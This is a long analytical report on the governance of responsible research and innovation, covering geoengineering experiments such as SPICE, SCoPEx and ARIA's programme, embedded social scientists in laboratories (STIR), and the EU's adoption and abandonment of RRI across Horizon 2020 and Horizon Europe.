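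Some of the scientists felt, with some reason, that the process was out of proportion to a harmless test. SPICE had won its grant and passed an ethical review, and the physical risk was negligible. Its engineers then had to answer for how their work might be used decades later, much as researchers were asked to do under the nanotechnology code. Macnaghten acknowledges that everyone had to invent their roles and responsibilities along the way, and his first lesson for the councils is about timing. If the councils had published the criteria before they awarded the grant, the applicants could have budgeted for the work or declined the money. They might also have disclosed the patent application at the start.

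Macnaghten's other lessons are less comforting to the scientists. He thinks talk of physical risk can mislead, and that research is hard to govern separately from its eventual use. A funder that considers only the proposed test will nearly always find it acceptable, because each step is small.

Owen had deeper doubts about what he had helped to build. In his 2014 chapter he asks whether solar geoengineering research is a legitimate thing to govern at all, and concludes that this "remains to be democratically decided, if indeed it ever can be". He argues that learned societies and academics had been making such research respectable by drawing up principles for doing it properly, and admits that his own chapter might add to this. A stage gate has the same weakness because it assumes that some version of the project could pass, and a panel in one country has little standing to decide that for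 the rest of the world.

Most of this account comes from people who took part in the events. In *The EPSRC's Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective*, Murphy, Parry and Walls (2016) noted that the only critical studies of the case at the time were by scholars directly involved in it. They interviewed key participants too, and found applied scientists, social scientists and funding officials working in three largely separate traditions and slowly developing a common language. For the time being, they recommended the modest aim of coordinating these groups better at a local level.

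### Harvard's advisory committee

The closest American parallel is SCoPEx (the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment). Researchers at Harvard planned to release a kilogram or two of mineral dust from a balloon about 20 km up and measure how it behaved. Private donors provided much of the money, so no research council could impose a gate. Harvard instead set up an independent advisory committee in 2019.

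The team wanted to begin by testing its equipment on a flight from northern Sweden in June 2021, without releasing any particles. In February the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, joined Swedish environmental groups in objecting that nobody had consulted them. The following month the committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had engaged with people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, pulled out. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without a flight.

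As with SPICE, people the organisers had not yet spoken to objected, and an equipment test that posed almost no physical danger did not go ahead. The Harvard committee gave firmer advice than the SPICE panel, telling the researchers not to fly for the time being. But it did so only after the objections had arrived, and the launch company's withdrawal would have grounded the balloon anyway.

### Britain tries again

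Two British public funders have since funded more research on the subject. The Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), which had helped to pay for SPICE, is spending £10.5 million on four projects that use only computer models and historical data. The newer Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £56.8 million programme of 22 research teams, and five of its projects include outdoor experiments. Symes (2026) reports in *Exploring Climate Cooling* that Watson leads one of the programme's other projects, which is developing drones to fly through volcanic eruptions.

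ARIA's procedure fixes several faults in the SPICE gate. ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance* requires that the effects of an experiment fade within 24 hours or be fully reversible, and that the researchers consult local communities and commission an independent environmental and legal assessment. An oversight committee, of which Stilgoe is a member, then recommends approval, changes or refusal. ARIA's chief executive makes the decision and must publish the committee's letter and a reply before the work starts. Committee members may criticise the decision in public. Every team has also signed a pledge to publish its data and to license any patents free of charge for research. The pledge doesn't forbid patents, but it means the subject comes up at the start.

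The first decision concerned a project led by the University of Cambridge to thicken Arctic sea ice by pumping seawater onto it in winter, when the water freezes quickly. The test sites were in Nunavut, northern Canada. The Exploring Climate Cooling Oversight Committee (2025) recommended approval in a letter of 9 December 2025, as long as ARIA confirmed that the project complied with the law and respected Indigenous rights, and the researchers kept working with local communities. The members did not think they could judge the test by its small size alone. They quoted the mission statement of one of the partners, Real Ice, which aims to "prove and scale" methods of restoring sea ice, and wrote that this larger context "cannot be ignored".

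For that reason they wanted ARIA to seek consent from the national and international organisations that represent Inuit, as well as from the communities near the sites. They suggested that ARIA could consider postponing the experiments if it did not have that consent by the planned start date.

The chief executive, Ilan Gur, approved the funding nine days later. In its reply, ARIA (2025) accepted most of the advice and added an independent legal assessment as a condition. Gur was satisfied that the two communities concerned had consented. He told staff to use their "very best efforts" to consult the wider Inuit bodies before the experiment began, but described their consent as something to build over time and did not require it. Work began in January 2026. The committee had only raised postponement as a possibility, so Gur did not overrule it. But postponement was the only suggestion that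 could have delayed the experiment, and it did not become a condition. Both letters are public, so anyone can check this, which is an improvement on 2011.

### What the public asked for in 2025

NERC also commissioned a new public dialogue, much larger than the one for SPICE. Hopkins Van Mil's *Solar radiation modification* (2026) describes how 52 people from across the UK spent more than 17 hours on the subject in September and October 2025 and heard from 19 specialists. The organisers made sure that participants held a range of opinions on climate change, and two described themselves as sceptics.

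The results were close to those of 2011. Many participants strongly supported research, especially with computer models, as long as it followed ethical principles. Few wanted the technology used, except perhaps as a last resort. Participants were divided about outdoor experiments. Some thought models were too simple to rely on, or feared that years of modelling would waste time, while others worried that outdoor tests could make things worse.

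They did propose conditions for any outdoor test. It should be small and safe, and the people living nearby should approve it. Rich countries should not use poorer ones as a testing ground. A governing body, preferably a global one, should also approve each experiment before it starts. ARIA's rules largely meet the first two conditions. They cannot provide for global approval because no global body exists to give it.

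An agreed framework for governing stratospheric particles is unlikely soon. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three simulated crises in which 35 academics, policy experts and campaigners played governments and other parties negotiating over the particles. None of the three groups agreed on one. Players acting for states protected their own experiments by exploiting the unclear boundary between research and use, which also troubled Macnaghten and Owen. If funders took the participants' condition literally, they would have to stop outdoor research for the foreseeable future.

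The dialogue could not have determined that choice, because NERC had already settled on modelling and ARIA had announced its programme by the time the workshops began. Hopkins Van Mil acknowledges that participants did not examine outdoor experiments in depth and recommends a separate exercise on them. NERC says the principles will inform how its parent agency, UKRI, approaches such research. That is a much looser commitment than in 2011, when the public's views went to a panel that was about to make a recommendation.

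There is still time to hold that exercise before anyone runs a test in Britain. ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* lists up to three British experiments, none of which has a confirmed site. In one, researchers would use drones to electrically charge a patch of fog the size of a football field, in the winter of 2027 at the earliest. In another, they would spray seawater into the air, in 2028 at the earliest, to see whether it brightens clouds. In the third, they would expose a few milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere inside a glider and bring all of it back.

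## Can it change decisions inside the laboratory?

A stage gate lets a funder influence a project once, but many of the choices that shape the result come later, when a doctoral student picks a chemical, abandons an experiment or decides how to dispose of the waste. Erik Fisher, a science policy scholar, developed a method that focuses on these choices. *Midstream Modulation of Technology* (Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham, 2006) compares the development of a technology to a stream. Upstream, policy makers and funders decide what research to authorise. Downstream, regulators, buyers and users decide whether to adopt the results. Midstream, scientists and engineers decide how to do the work. "Midstream modulation" means adjusting those decisions with society in mind.

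Intervening midstream partly avoids Collingridge's control dilemma, because researchers at the bench know more about what they are making than the funder did and can still change it more easily than a regulator could. But Fisher and colleagues expected few chances to change a technology's course and many to make researchers aware of their own part in it. They took the idea of modulation from Arie Rip, who argued that technological change has so much momentum that people can do little more than adjust what is already going on.

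Early interviews suggested that this awareness was scarce. In an April 2006 poster, *Integrating Societal Concerns into Nanotechnology Research*, Fisher reported that graduate researchers in a Colorado engineering laboratory had considerable influence over technical decisions. Yet they thought societal concerns were the group leader's responsibility and found it much easier to name possible benefits of their work than possible harms.

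### Mapping a decision

Fisher's method is now known as Socio-Technical Integration Research, or STIR. A social scientist or philosopher joins a laboratory, usually for 12 weeks, and begins by interviewing the participants about their research and its place in society. The visitor then watches experiments, attends group meetings and meets regularly with each participant to discuss a decision that is still open. At the end, the visitor repeats the interviews and compares the answers.

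*Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* (Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn, 2026) describes the protocol for these conversations as a grid with four boxes. The researcher names an opportunity, which is a decision they will soon have to make. Considerations are all the factors that bear on it, whether technical, financial or moral. Alternatives are the different ways of dealing with the opportunity, and outcomes are the most likely choice and its possible consequences. The pair can go back to any box, since a new consideration may suggest a new alternative. The visitor finishes by checking the notes with the researcher.

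STIR scholars sort the modulation they observe into three levels. It is de facto when values and assumptions influence a decision without anyone recognising it. It becomes reflexive when the researcher notices the influence, and deliberate when the researcher changes something as a result.

Schuurbiers (2011), in *What happens in the Lab*, describes a conversation that moved from the de facto level to the reflexive one. A doctoral student at Delft University of Technology had to put either a human or a mouse gene into a micro-organism. He discussed only technical matters with his supervisors, but he chose the mouse gene partly because it felt safer. Schuurbiers, the visiting scholar, objected that a gene is just a sequence of base pairs. The student answered that using the human gene would put "a piece of human in a micro-organism". By his own account, he had never thought through the moral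 reservation he was acting on. He kept the mouse gene, so the conversation did not lead to a deliberate change.

### A change of catalyst

Fisher's own fieldwork at the University of Colorado in Boulder changed a decision. A doctoral student there grew carbon nanotubes, microscopic carbon cylinders that form with the help of a metal catalyst. *Laboratory Engagements* (Fisher, 2008) sets out the decision using the protocol.

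| Part of the protocol | The nanotube decision |
|---|---|
| Opportunity | Whether nanotubes would grow inside a fibre |
| Considerations | The fibre's properties and awkward size, the experimental procedure, and the lack of any known application ("Why not try it and see") |
| Alternatives | At first only ferrocene, an iron compound, as the catalyst; then "Maybe ferrofluid", a liquid containing magnetic particles |
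| Outcomes | With ferrocene, a failed experiment; with ferrofluid, "Now it's actually turning out to be something" |

Fisher's slides also quote the remark "Ferrocene is messy", and he counts the change of catalyst as a change in environmental, health and safety practice. The student's thesis, dated August 2007, describes growing nanotubes with ferrofluid inside quartz tubes and fibres as small as 50 micrometres, so the evidence for the change does not depend on anyone's memory.

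The reason for the change is less certain. The ferrocene experiment had failed, which would lead most engineers to try something else. Fisher says the discussions rescued a research project, and they may well have helped the student think of the alternative sooner. But the less messy catalyst was also the one that worked, so the case doesn't show what the student would have done if the safer option had produced worse results.

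For 12 weeks of this fieldwork, Fisher worked closely with three graduate researchers. According to *nanotechnology and society*, a summary of the study, he tried only to make them aware that they could alter their decisions, not to alter those decisions himself. Some had objected at first that "it's not our job", or even that "It will only make us safer". Fisher found that all three became more aware of the choices they were making, and that two went from resisting the exercise to supporting it. One introduced the new catalyst, modified a disposal method and the experimental set-up, and drew up safety rules.

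Three people is a very small sample, and the person who judged the changes had designed the method. He was also not entirely an outsider, because Roop Mahajan, one of his advisers and a co-author, was a professor in the laboratory's department.

### Twenty laboratories

The US National Science Foundation then paid for a larger test. In *STIR*, their annual report to the foundation, Fisher and Guston (2012) describe how ten doctoral students each studied two comparable laboratories in different places. The 20 laboratories were in ten countries.

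At first, the students often heard that there was nothing to study. One laboratory director told Shannon Conley, a political scientist, "We don't really make decisions around here." Later, a researcher in the same study exclaimed, "I guess this really is a decision!" at the end of an exercise.

Some laboratories also changed what they did. One researcher was testing whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates, and found none in the wet part of the cycle. He then tested the dry part, an idea that had come up in an earlier session with the protocol, and found plenty. Conley's first laboratory started a newsletter for patients. Fisher and Guston link at least six of the ten students to changes that the laboratories considered productive.

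Bastien Miorin, a collaborator on the project, asked how an environmental engineering laboratory disposed of its nanomaterials. One researcher called the conversation "a waste of time". Soon afterwards, the same researcher stopped putting nanomaterials in the municipal waste and called a meeting to decide whether they were hazardous, but the group couldn't settle the question. The researcher concluded that such discussions are useful even when they change nothing immediately, because they can reveal gaps in policy that only people working in the laboratory would notice.

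Schuurbiers, one of the ten students, spent 8 to 12 hours a week in laboratories at Delft and Arizona State University. He worked closely with four doctoral students in molecular biology and interviewed four others only at the beginning and end, as a rough control group. He does not report how the controls' answers changed, so the comparison can't show whether the four he worked with would have changed anyway.

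Schuurbiers's best-known result concerned lab coats. At a group meeting he mentioned that people handling acrylamide, a toxic chemical, wore two pairs of gloves but opened cupboards without taking off the outer pair. This started an argument about safety rules in general, and within days several people were wearing their lab coats again. He points out that the conversation achieved what regulations had not, though a persuasive safety officer might have brought about the same change.

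A year and a half after the second study, the laboratory's director said that some changes had "stuck" and others had not. This account is more useful than most of the evidence because it comes from someone other than the visiting scholar, long after the visit. The director suspected that changes lasted only if they connected to the student's own research motivations. If so, changes that mainly benefit other people are the least likely to last.

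### How much of it is talk?

The COVID-19 study shows how much the answer depends on what scholars count as a change. Yaddanapudi and colleagues recruited five early-career researchers from a large German project. After a first in-person session, three continued by video. One of the five left after five weeks for lack of time.

One participant first said that public engagement took time away from the laboratory, but by week 12 promised to "absolutely join" the institute's open science day. Yaddanapudi and colleagues class this as deliberate modulation, which they define as an observable shift in practice, although it was only a plan. The participant had also just had "very nice reflections from the public", which might have prompted the promise without any protocol. Two other participants did act. One looked for ways to make a product cheaper, and the other started to redistribute project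 money within a research group.

Much of the remaining evidence is that people answered the same question differently after three months of conversation with someone who plainly cared about the answer. They may have changed their minds, or they may have learned which answers sound good. Checking notes with participants helps prevent misquotation, but it doesn't correct for answers given out of politeness. The participants were also volunteers, in laboratories whose directors had agreed to have a visitor.

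Similar doubts apply outside laboratories. *The implementation of embedded researchers in policy, public services, and commercial settings* maps the evidence on such placements and finds it unclear what outcomes to expect from them or how long those outcomes would last.

Fisher and Guston make a limited claim in reply. They call the changes "proofs of concept", meaning evidence that such collaboration can alter research, not evidence of how often it will. The catalyst and nanomaterial waste examples are enough to support that claim, but a funder deciding whether to place a scholar in every laboratory would also need to know how often laboratories make similar changes without one.

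### A guest in the laboratory

Most of the documented changes helped a laboratory do its planned work more safely or efficiently. This is partly by design. Flipse and colleagues, who applied midstream modulation in the biotechnology industry, describe the method as guiding research to include broader social aspects "rather than radically changing" it.

The students Schuurbiers worked with did discuss the purpose of their research. They argued that nobody can predict which research will benefit society, so society should not demand relevance. Yet private organisations that wanted practical applications paid for most of their projects. Schuurbiers asked one student how an investor should choose between projects if nobody could predict the benefits. The student thought policy should follow majority opinion, so Schuurbiers asked whether he would quit if most Europeans rejected genetic modification.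 "Probably not like that," the student said. The students came to see that their position was inconsistent, but they carried on with their projects. Schuurbiers accepts that the discussions were valuable mainly for the thinking they prompted, not for any visible change in practice.

The philosopher Federica Lucivero came closer to affecting a laboratory's purpose. She told an American research group that it was now justifying its work with two contradictory visions of the future. The director acknowledged a possible tension and suggested it might be nearly time to reconsider the research agenda. It helped that she was talking to the director. Most STIR participants are doctoral students, who can change details such as the choice of catalyst but can seldom change the aim of a grant.

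Embedded scholars' position as visitors makes it even harder for them to challenge a project. Schuurbiers writes that they are guests who depend on their hosts' acceptance, so "critical views cannot be allowed to disrupt good relationships". He credits Anthony Stavrianakis, another of the ten students, with the point that scholars have no "jurisdiction" in a serious moral disagreement.

Scholars also win trust by being useful. Schuurbiers suggested ways to save time on experiments, and Conley learned laboratory techniques well enough to help a scientist get better results. Someone who has helped make an experiment work is badly placed to argue that it should stop. Schuurbiers quotes the sociologist Brian Wynne's warning that scholars in this position may become part of the power structures they ought to challenge.

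Schuurbiers replies that scholars have to be useful before researchers will listen to them. The students became willing to discuss the values behind their research only after they found that the meetings helped with the research, and he thinks critics who stay outside the laboratory may achieve less. Yaddanapudi and colleagues say instead that the scholar should not bring in values or suggestions, and should only ask questions that draw out the researcher's own. This protects researchers from being preached at, but it also means that a concern the researcher doesn't share may never come up, whereas Schuurbiers was willing to argue.

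Schuurbiers, like Fisher and colleagues, says that laboratory visits should accompany action by institutions and policy makers. A funder could, for example, pay the scholar directly and agree to hear any serious concerns. That would give the scholar some of the missing authority, but researchers might speak less freely to someone who reports to their funder.

### Bringing in the people affected

STIR adds one outsider to the laboratory, and that person represents nobody else. Constructive technology assessment, the Dutch approach that Rip helped develop, involves more people. At its meetings, developers typically discuss scenarios of a technology's future with users, regulators and critics, and may leave with new criteria that a product must meet. Patient groups and insurers, unlike an embedded scholar, have their own interests to defend and can keep working without the laboratory's goodwill.

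The drawback of public engagement is that it happens away from the research. Fisher and colleagues point out that researchers have to apply what they learn from the public when the public is not there, and that it is often unclear how a broad concern bears on a technical choice. In the nanotube case, a scenario workshop might have raised worries about toxic materials, but probably not the possibility of using ferrofluid. Fisher and colleagues therefore recommend combining the approaches.

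AI researchers have shown some interest in working with social scientists. Four professors interviewed for *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) wanted research on fair AI to draw more on other perspectives, and one complained that colleagues treated fairness as "just another machine learning problem". Several other researchers had only superficial contact with people outside their field.

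Google has tried a shorter exercise that uses scenarios but no outside participants. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, describe more than 70 workshops held between 2019 and 2025 with about 1,000 people from the company's product and research teams. Over one or two days, each team works through a future scenario in which its technology raises ethical problems. Team members play users, regulators, affected communities and people who want to misuse the product. Playing a member of an affected community may give an engineer new ideas, but nobody from that community is there to correct mistakes. The team finishes by drafting commitments to put into its project plans.

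Lange and colleagues, most of whom work or used to work at Google, are frank about the limits of their evidence. The teams volunteered, the facilitators followed up only where they could, and there were no formal outcome measures. Instead, the paper offers a useful list of 24 ways a workshop can lose engineers' trust, for example when facilitators do not understand the technology or senior staff dominate the discussion. Lange and colleagues also say that the process allows teams to decide that some aims are not worth pursuing, but without systematic follow-up, it is hard to know how often a team has done so.

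## Why did the European Union adopt RRI and then drop it?

The European Commission can influence thousands of researchers because it runs the framework programmes, the multi-year schemes through which the EU funds research. Officials introduced RRI near the end of the seventh programme (2007–2013) and made it policy across the eighth, Horizon 2020 (2014–2020). It had almost disappeared from the rules by the ninth, Horizon Europe (2021–2027).

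The fullest accounts come from people who were involved. Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten, three of RRI's founders, argue in *An unfinished journey?* (2021) that officials reduced an ambitious idea to a list of policies they already had. In *The Drama of Responsible Research and Innovation* (2023), Griessler, Braun and two colleagues, all of whom had worked on EU-funded RRI projects, put more of the blame on divisions among RRI's supporters and on their weak position inside the Commission.

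### A new name for a threatened programme

In 2001, after the controversies over BSE and GM crops, the Commission set up a directorate for science and society within its research department. Griessler and colleagues report that funding for the subject grew from 88 million euros in the sixth framework programme (2002–2006) to 280 million in the seventh. *A new Horizon for Society?* (Meier and Byland, 2020), a report for Switzerland's research liaison office in Brussels, gives 80 million and 330 million. The directorate had a staff of 140.

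In 2010 a new director general took over the research department. According to Griessler and colleagues, the department then closed the directorate, cut the staff working on science and society to 40 and put them in a unit called "Ethics and Gender". One official later recalled that the staff spent a day discussing how to make their work more politically relevant and "happened to coin the expression RRI". The researchers who recorded this account called the term a "survival strategy".

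The founders describe a more intellectual origin. They trace RRI to the debates over nanotechnology, to the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which strengthened the case for collective responsibility, and to the Lund Declaration of 2009, which called for European research to address "grand challenges" such as climate change and ageing. But Owen and colleagues also acknowledge the pressure on the budget. Horizon 2020 was to cover innovation as much as science, so a programme on science and society had to address innovation to survive. The two accounts fit together fairly well, because the ideas were already in circulation and officials needed a name under which to keep funding them.

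### From Brussels to Rome

The delegates at the Brussels workshop of May 2011 were mostly academics and science policy officials, and few if any had heard of RRI before. After two days they agreed that it was "a moral imperative" to protect the environment, meet social needs, reflect European values and benefit as many people as possible. Hardly anyone would object to these aims, but they gave researchers little idea of what to do.

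Within a year, RRI had the support of Máire Geoghegan-Quinn, the European commissioner for research. In April 2012 she told a conference in Odense, Denmark, that policy makers had a duty to create a framework that encouraged responsible research and innovation, and she presented RRI as a theme for the whole of Horizon 2020. Robert Madelin, who ran the Commission's department for digital technology, also backed the idea.

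Even so, the Commission's proposal for Horizon 2020 did not include RRI or a successor to the science and society programme. Griessler and colleagues report that both were added only after the European Parliament asked for amendments. The founders leave this out of their account, which credits well-placed officials. The need for amendments suggests that RRI never had secure support within the Commission, even while a commissioner was promoting it.

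In 2013, before the EU set the Horizon 2020 budget, the Commission published four options for strengthening RRI, ranging from business as usual to a legally binding initiative. Gilles Laroche, the head of the existing science and society programme, had suggested a legally binding initiative two years earlier. The Commission chose the second option, "improved business as usual".

RRI's founders had wanted much more than a modest improvement to existing programmes. They thought that governments since the Second World War had mostly tried to speed up innovation and left its direction to scientists and markets. Under RRI, companies, public bodies and citizens would share responsibility for choosing the social problems that innovation should address, and institutions would change to make this possible. Improved programmes could pay for experiments along these lines, but they could not reorganise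 the innovation system.

The high point came in November 2014, when delegates at a three-day conference in Rome produced the Rome Declaration on Responsible Research and Innovation. They defined RRI as the continuing process of aligning research and innovation with "the values, needs and expectations of society" and called on European institutions, national governments, research funders and others to build it into their work. A footnote listed six dimensions, which officials called the RRI keys, and in practice it had more influence than the definition.

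### How budget lines became keys

Meier and Byland explain what each key covered.

| Key | What it covered |
|---|---|
| Gender equality | The balance of women and men in research teams and decision-making bodies, and attention to gender in the research itself |
| Research ethics | Research integrity, compliance with ethical principles and law, and acceptability to society |
| Science education | Teaching, science communication and making scientific careers more attractive |
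| Open access | Free and early access to publications and data |
| Public engagement | Dialogue between researchers and others, including on what to research |
| Governance | Changes to institutions that would support the other five keys |

This list puzzled academics who knew the earlier definitions, which had left out gender and barely covered science education. According to Owen and colleagues, the keys were the headings under which the science and society programme had already been spending its money. Calling them RRI allowed officials to carry existing work, and the staff who managed it, into Horizon 2020. Officials soon reduced the six keys to five because governance was too hard to turn into calls for proposals.

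The keys had advantages. Researchers recognised the terms, and officials could invite bids on a topic such as open access and count the results. Counting the women on a research team is much easier than judging whether the team has thought properly about the future. Some of the keys also addressed problems that were serious in their own right, as the founders accept about gender inequality in science.

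However, no key covered anticipation or responsiveness. The engineers designing sensors to monitor frail people at home could do something under each of the five keys by recruiting a balanced team, passing an ethics review, publishing their data, visiting schools and holding a public meeting. They could do all this without asking whether monitoring was the right answer or being prepared to change the design. The keys were also not clearly connected, so a project could work on one and ignore the rest.

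Some academics tried to broaden the list of keys while advising the Commission. In 2015 an expert group chaired by Roger Strand proposed indicators for measuring progress on the keys and added social justice and sustainability to the list. Most of the indicators were qualitative, and researchers could choose the ones that suited their work. The Commission had asked for specific, measurable indicators, and it funded another project, MoRRI, that was meant to come closer to meeting that request.

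Other researchers quietly worked around the keys by covering them in their required reports to the Commission and putting their own ideas in their academic papers. Strand and a colleague, whom Griessler and colleagues quote, called this "subversive humanism, usually the mildest sort".

### A theme for the whole of Horizon 2020

Horizon 2020 was the first framework programme whose legal basis mentioned RRI. Its dedicated programme, Science with and for Society, had funded about 150 RRI projects by 2020. Its budget of 462 million euros was large for research on responsibility, but well under 1 per cent of Horizon 2020's total.

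RRI was also supposed to influence how the EU spent the rest of the money. The law made it a "cross-cutting issue", a theme for every part of Horizon 2020, and the Commission earmarked half a billion euros for RRI within the budgets for industrial technology and social challenges. In 2014 and 2015, officials mentioned RRI explicitly in 6 of the 22 thematic work programmes, the documents in which the EU tells applicants what it will fund. In 2016 and 2017, they mentioned it in 16.

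The projects changed less than the paperwork. Project officers flagged any project in which citizens, civil society organisations or "other societal actors" helped to shape the research agenda or content. By January 2020 they had flagged 11 per cent of all projects. The figure was about 80 per cent within Science with and for Society, 2.4 per cent in a scheme for small businesses and 0.3 per cent at the European Research Council, which funds basic research proposed by individual scientists.

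These figures are rough, because "other societal actors" covers many people and the public database did not show why an officer had flagged a project. Still, they suggest that RRI was common mainly where the Commission was funding RRI itself. Meier and Byland found that applicants and evaluators did not always know what the term meant for a particular call, and that nobody adequately checked whether projects followed through. A former chair of the programme's expert advisory group suggested that RRI might be "only a fashionable label".

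### Open science takes over

Von Schomberg, who had written the best-known definition of RRI, left the unit responsible for it in 2012, before Horizon 2020 began. Several colleagues soon followed. Owen and colleagues say the remaining staff had neither the resources nor the backing to develop the policy much beyond the keys.

Geoghegan-Quinn's successor, Carlos Moedas, had different priorities. In a speech in June 2015, he set three goals for European research: "Open Innovation, Open Science and Open to the World". The following year, national governments adopted the open science agenda in the Council of the European Union.

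Open science overlaps with RRI. Supporters of open science want researchers to share data and findings early, work with people outside universities and involve the public, for example through citizen science, in which volunteers help carry out research. But open science is largely a way of making science more efficient and reliable, and researchers can practise it without discussing whether a project is a good idea.

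The founders nevertheless see open science as a useful step, because people outside a project cannot respond to work they do not know about. They also credit its supporters with starting to reform how universities reward researchers, which RRI had largely failed to do. If a promotion committee counts only publications, a scientist has little reason to spend time on public dialogue, even if the Commission asks for it in its funding calls.

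In June 2019 the research department merged the Science with and for Society unit into a new Open Science unit. That month, members of the RRI community met in Brussels, worried by the Commission's proposal for Horizon Europe, which included no successor to their programme. Many large EU-funded projects signed a joint declaration asking the Commission to keep RRI as a central objective, with its own budget, and to fund a hub to advise other projects. They warned that the EU would be cutting support just as universities and other institutions were beginning to change.

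The signatories had an obvious interest, since they were asking for more of the funding they already received. But institutions change slowly, and a seven-year programme is a short time to change them. Griessler and colleagues say officials noted such appeals and then largely ignored them. Meier and Byland describe a small success. After a public consultation, the Commission gave gender more weight in a revised planning document, which some campaigners called a "big win".

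The EU no longer organises money or staff around RRI. Horizon Europe has no dedicated programme for it, and it is no longer a cross-cutting issue. Promoting RRI is still one of the operational objectives in the more detailed law that implements Horizon Europe. A recital also encourages researchers to design "responsible research and innovation (RRI) agendas" with citizens, but recitals guide interpretation and create no obligations. Some related work can draw on a budget line of 400 million euros for reforming the European research system, but that money has to cover 14 lines of activity.

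Parts of the old package are now stronger. Applicants to Horizon Europe must explain how they will practise open science, and evaluators judge this as part of a proposal's scientific excellence. Universities and public bodies also need a gender equality plan to be eligible for funding. These rules can determine who gets a grant, whereas officers attached the RRI flag only while preparing grants for applicants already selected.

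### Why RRI lost

Owen and colleagues believe that their original vision was "a bridge too far" for the Commission. They want to return to it, and in particular to challenge the assumption that innovation is good in itself. They admit that the keys were practical, but say the keys made RRI look like a set of unrelated tasks.

Griessler and colleagues see the pursuit of that vision as part of the problem. They divide RRI's supporters into a "high church" of academics, who wanted a rigorous concept and deep institutional change, and a "low church" of officials, who needed something they could explain to colleagues and put into a work programme. Each group depended on the other, the academics for grants and the officials for ideas. But the academics criticised the keys, and the officials found the academics' debates over theory a hindrance.

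The Commission's definition of RRI kept changing. In 2011 it concerned whether innovation and its products were acceptable and desirable. By 2014 it listed areas such as science education and access to results. By 2021 officials had added anticipating social consequences, which academics had been asking for all along, but Horizon Europe was starting without a dedicated RRI programme. Griessler and colleagues think these compromises left RRI without a clear message that outsiders could support.

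RRI's opponents also held more of the senior posts. One official said that the director general of the research department thought of research as "the business of the academia and the industry" and saw civil society as a complication. Others in the Commission wanted research to produce growth and jobs, and feared that RRI would slow it down. Potential allies, such as specialists in research ethics, gender equality or corporate responsibility, had their own hard-won positions to protect and did not support RRI. Academics had no organisation for day-to-day lobbying and little access to the closed negotiations over Horizon Europe.

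A more united movement might have lobbied better, but a clearer message probably would not have saved RRI. The Commission broke up the package of keys even though they were clear, measurable and familiar. Griessler and colleagues argue more convincingly that people who controlled budgets and appointments did not want RRI, and that its supporters could not replace them or change their minds.

The keys probably saved RRI's budget in Horizon 2020, because they matched work the Commission was already doing. That overlap also made the package easy to split up, because open access, gender equality and research ethics each had their own supporters and could continue separately, but anticipation and responsiveness had no budget line of their own.

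Robinson, Simone and Mazzonetto (2020), in *RRI legacies*, were more hopeful. They argued that Horizon Europe had moved the emphasis from producing knowledge to innovation, and that this gave people with RRI experience a new chance to apply what they had learned about designing things with citizens. They could use it in the EU's "missions", large efforts to reach set goals in areas such as cancer and soil health. The founders shared some of this hope, but the missions may not last long enough to fulfil it, since the Commission now proposes to stop funding new research for them after 2030.

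### The programme that starts in 2028

The missions proposal is part of the plan for the next framework programme, which will run from 2028 to 2034 and keep the name Horizon Europe. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) proposes a budget of 175 billion euros, which the European Parliament describes as double the current amount. The Commission wants to tie the programme closely to a new European Competitiveness Fund. Of the 76 billion euros for the "Competitiveness and Society" section, about 68 billion would go to competitiveness and under 8 billion to society.

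RRI appears in neither the objectives nor the general principles of the proposed regulation, but several of its former components appear elsewhere in the text. The definition of open science includes "involving citizens and end users in research and innovation", and the Commission would continue to promote gender equality. For some calls, applicants would have to assess the ethics of their own project's objective, methods and likely impact. This self-assessment is the closest requirement to anticipation.

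The Commission also wants to make more use of stage gates, which responsible innovation scholars have long recommended. Programme managers at the European Innovation Council, which supports high-risk technologies and start-ups, would fund projects in stages and could stop them between stages. Their criteria would be very different from the SPICE panel's. Managers would ask whether a project could still deliver a disruptive technology, but would not have to ask whether the public wanted it.

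National governments responded in June 2026 with a revised regulation, published in the Council of the European Union's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), that strengthened some of the surviving parts of RRI. Gender equality would apply "by default" at every stage of research, and the social sciences and humanities would be included throughout the programme. They also added a recital to encourage the "responsible, ethical, and human-centric use" of AI, mainly as a tool for researchers and grant applicants.

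Governments also added a principle of research security, which they define as "anticipating and managing risks". Most of the risks they list involve foreign states obtaining sensitive technology or interfering with European research, but the list also includes the use of research to violate fundamental rights. Another new principle provides for funding calls devoted to "dual-use" technologies, which have both civilian and military applications. The purpose of research is especially important for these technologies, but governments did not add a requirement to discuss it with the public.

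None of this is final. The Council of the European Union left the budget out of its position while governments negotiate the EU's overall spending. Negotiators are separately working on the more detailed law on how to run the programme. The current version of that law contains the surviving RRI objective, and the Council reached a partial position on the law on 26 June 2026. The main regulation also needs the agreement of the Parliament, which has restored RRI to a Commission proposal once before.

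## Has it changed universities and funding bodies?

Several research teams had been looking for the change in universities and other institutions that RRI's supporters described to the Commission in 2019, and they mostly found little of it. The EU paid for much of this work, and many of the researchers had spent years promoting RRI. They had reasons to hope for success, so their disappointing results are fairly credible. Their explanations call for more caution, because they tend to blame how officials carried out the policy rather than the policy itself.

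### How far RRI got in Horizon 2020

The broadest study came from NewHoRRIzon, a project the Commission funded to help build RRI into research funding. Novitzky, Bernstein and colleagues published the main results in *Science* in July 2020 as *Improve alignment of research policy and societal values*. The team read the documents that turn EU policy into grants, from the overall strategy to funding calls, proposal templates and evaluation criteria, and looked for the six RRI keys. They also interviewed 257 people with a stake in the programme. They then used software to search the stated objectives of 13,644 projects for 10 to 12 keywords per key, which gave every project six scores.

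RRI was present in the strategy documents, weaker in the funding calls and largely absent from the criteria that evaluators used to choose projects. Many people who used the term did not understand it. Novitzky's commentary *Needed* (2020) described societal values and ethics as nearly absent from the projects' objectives.

The *Science* paper reports that more than 1,100 projects, worth 1.88 billion euros, related to at least some part of RRI, but it gives no single figure for the share that took it up. These would make up about 8 per cent of those the team searched and a little over 2 per cent of Horizon 2020's budget. Commission officers, using a different test, had flagged 11 per cent of projects.

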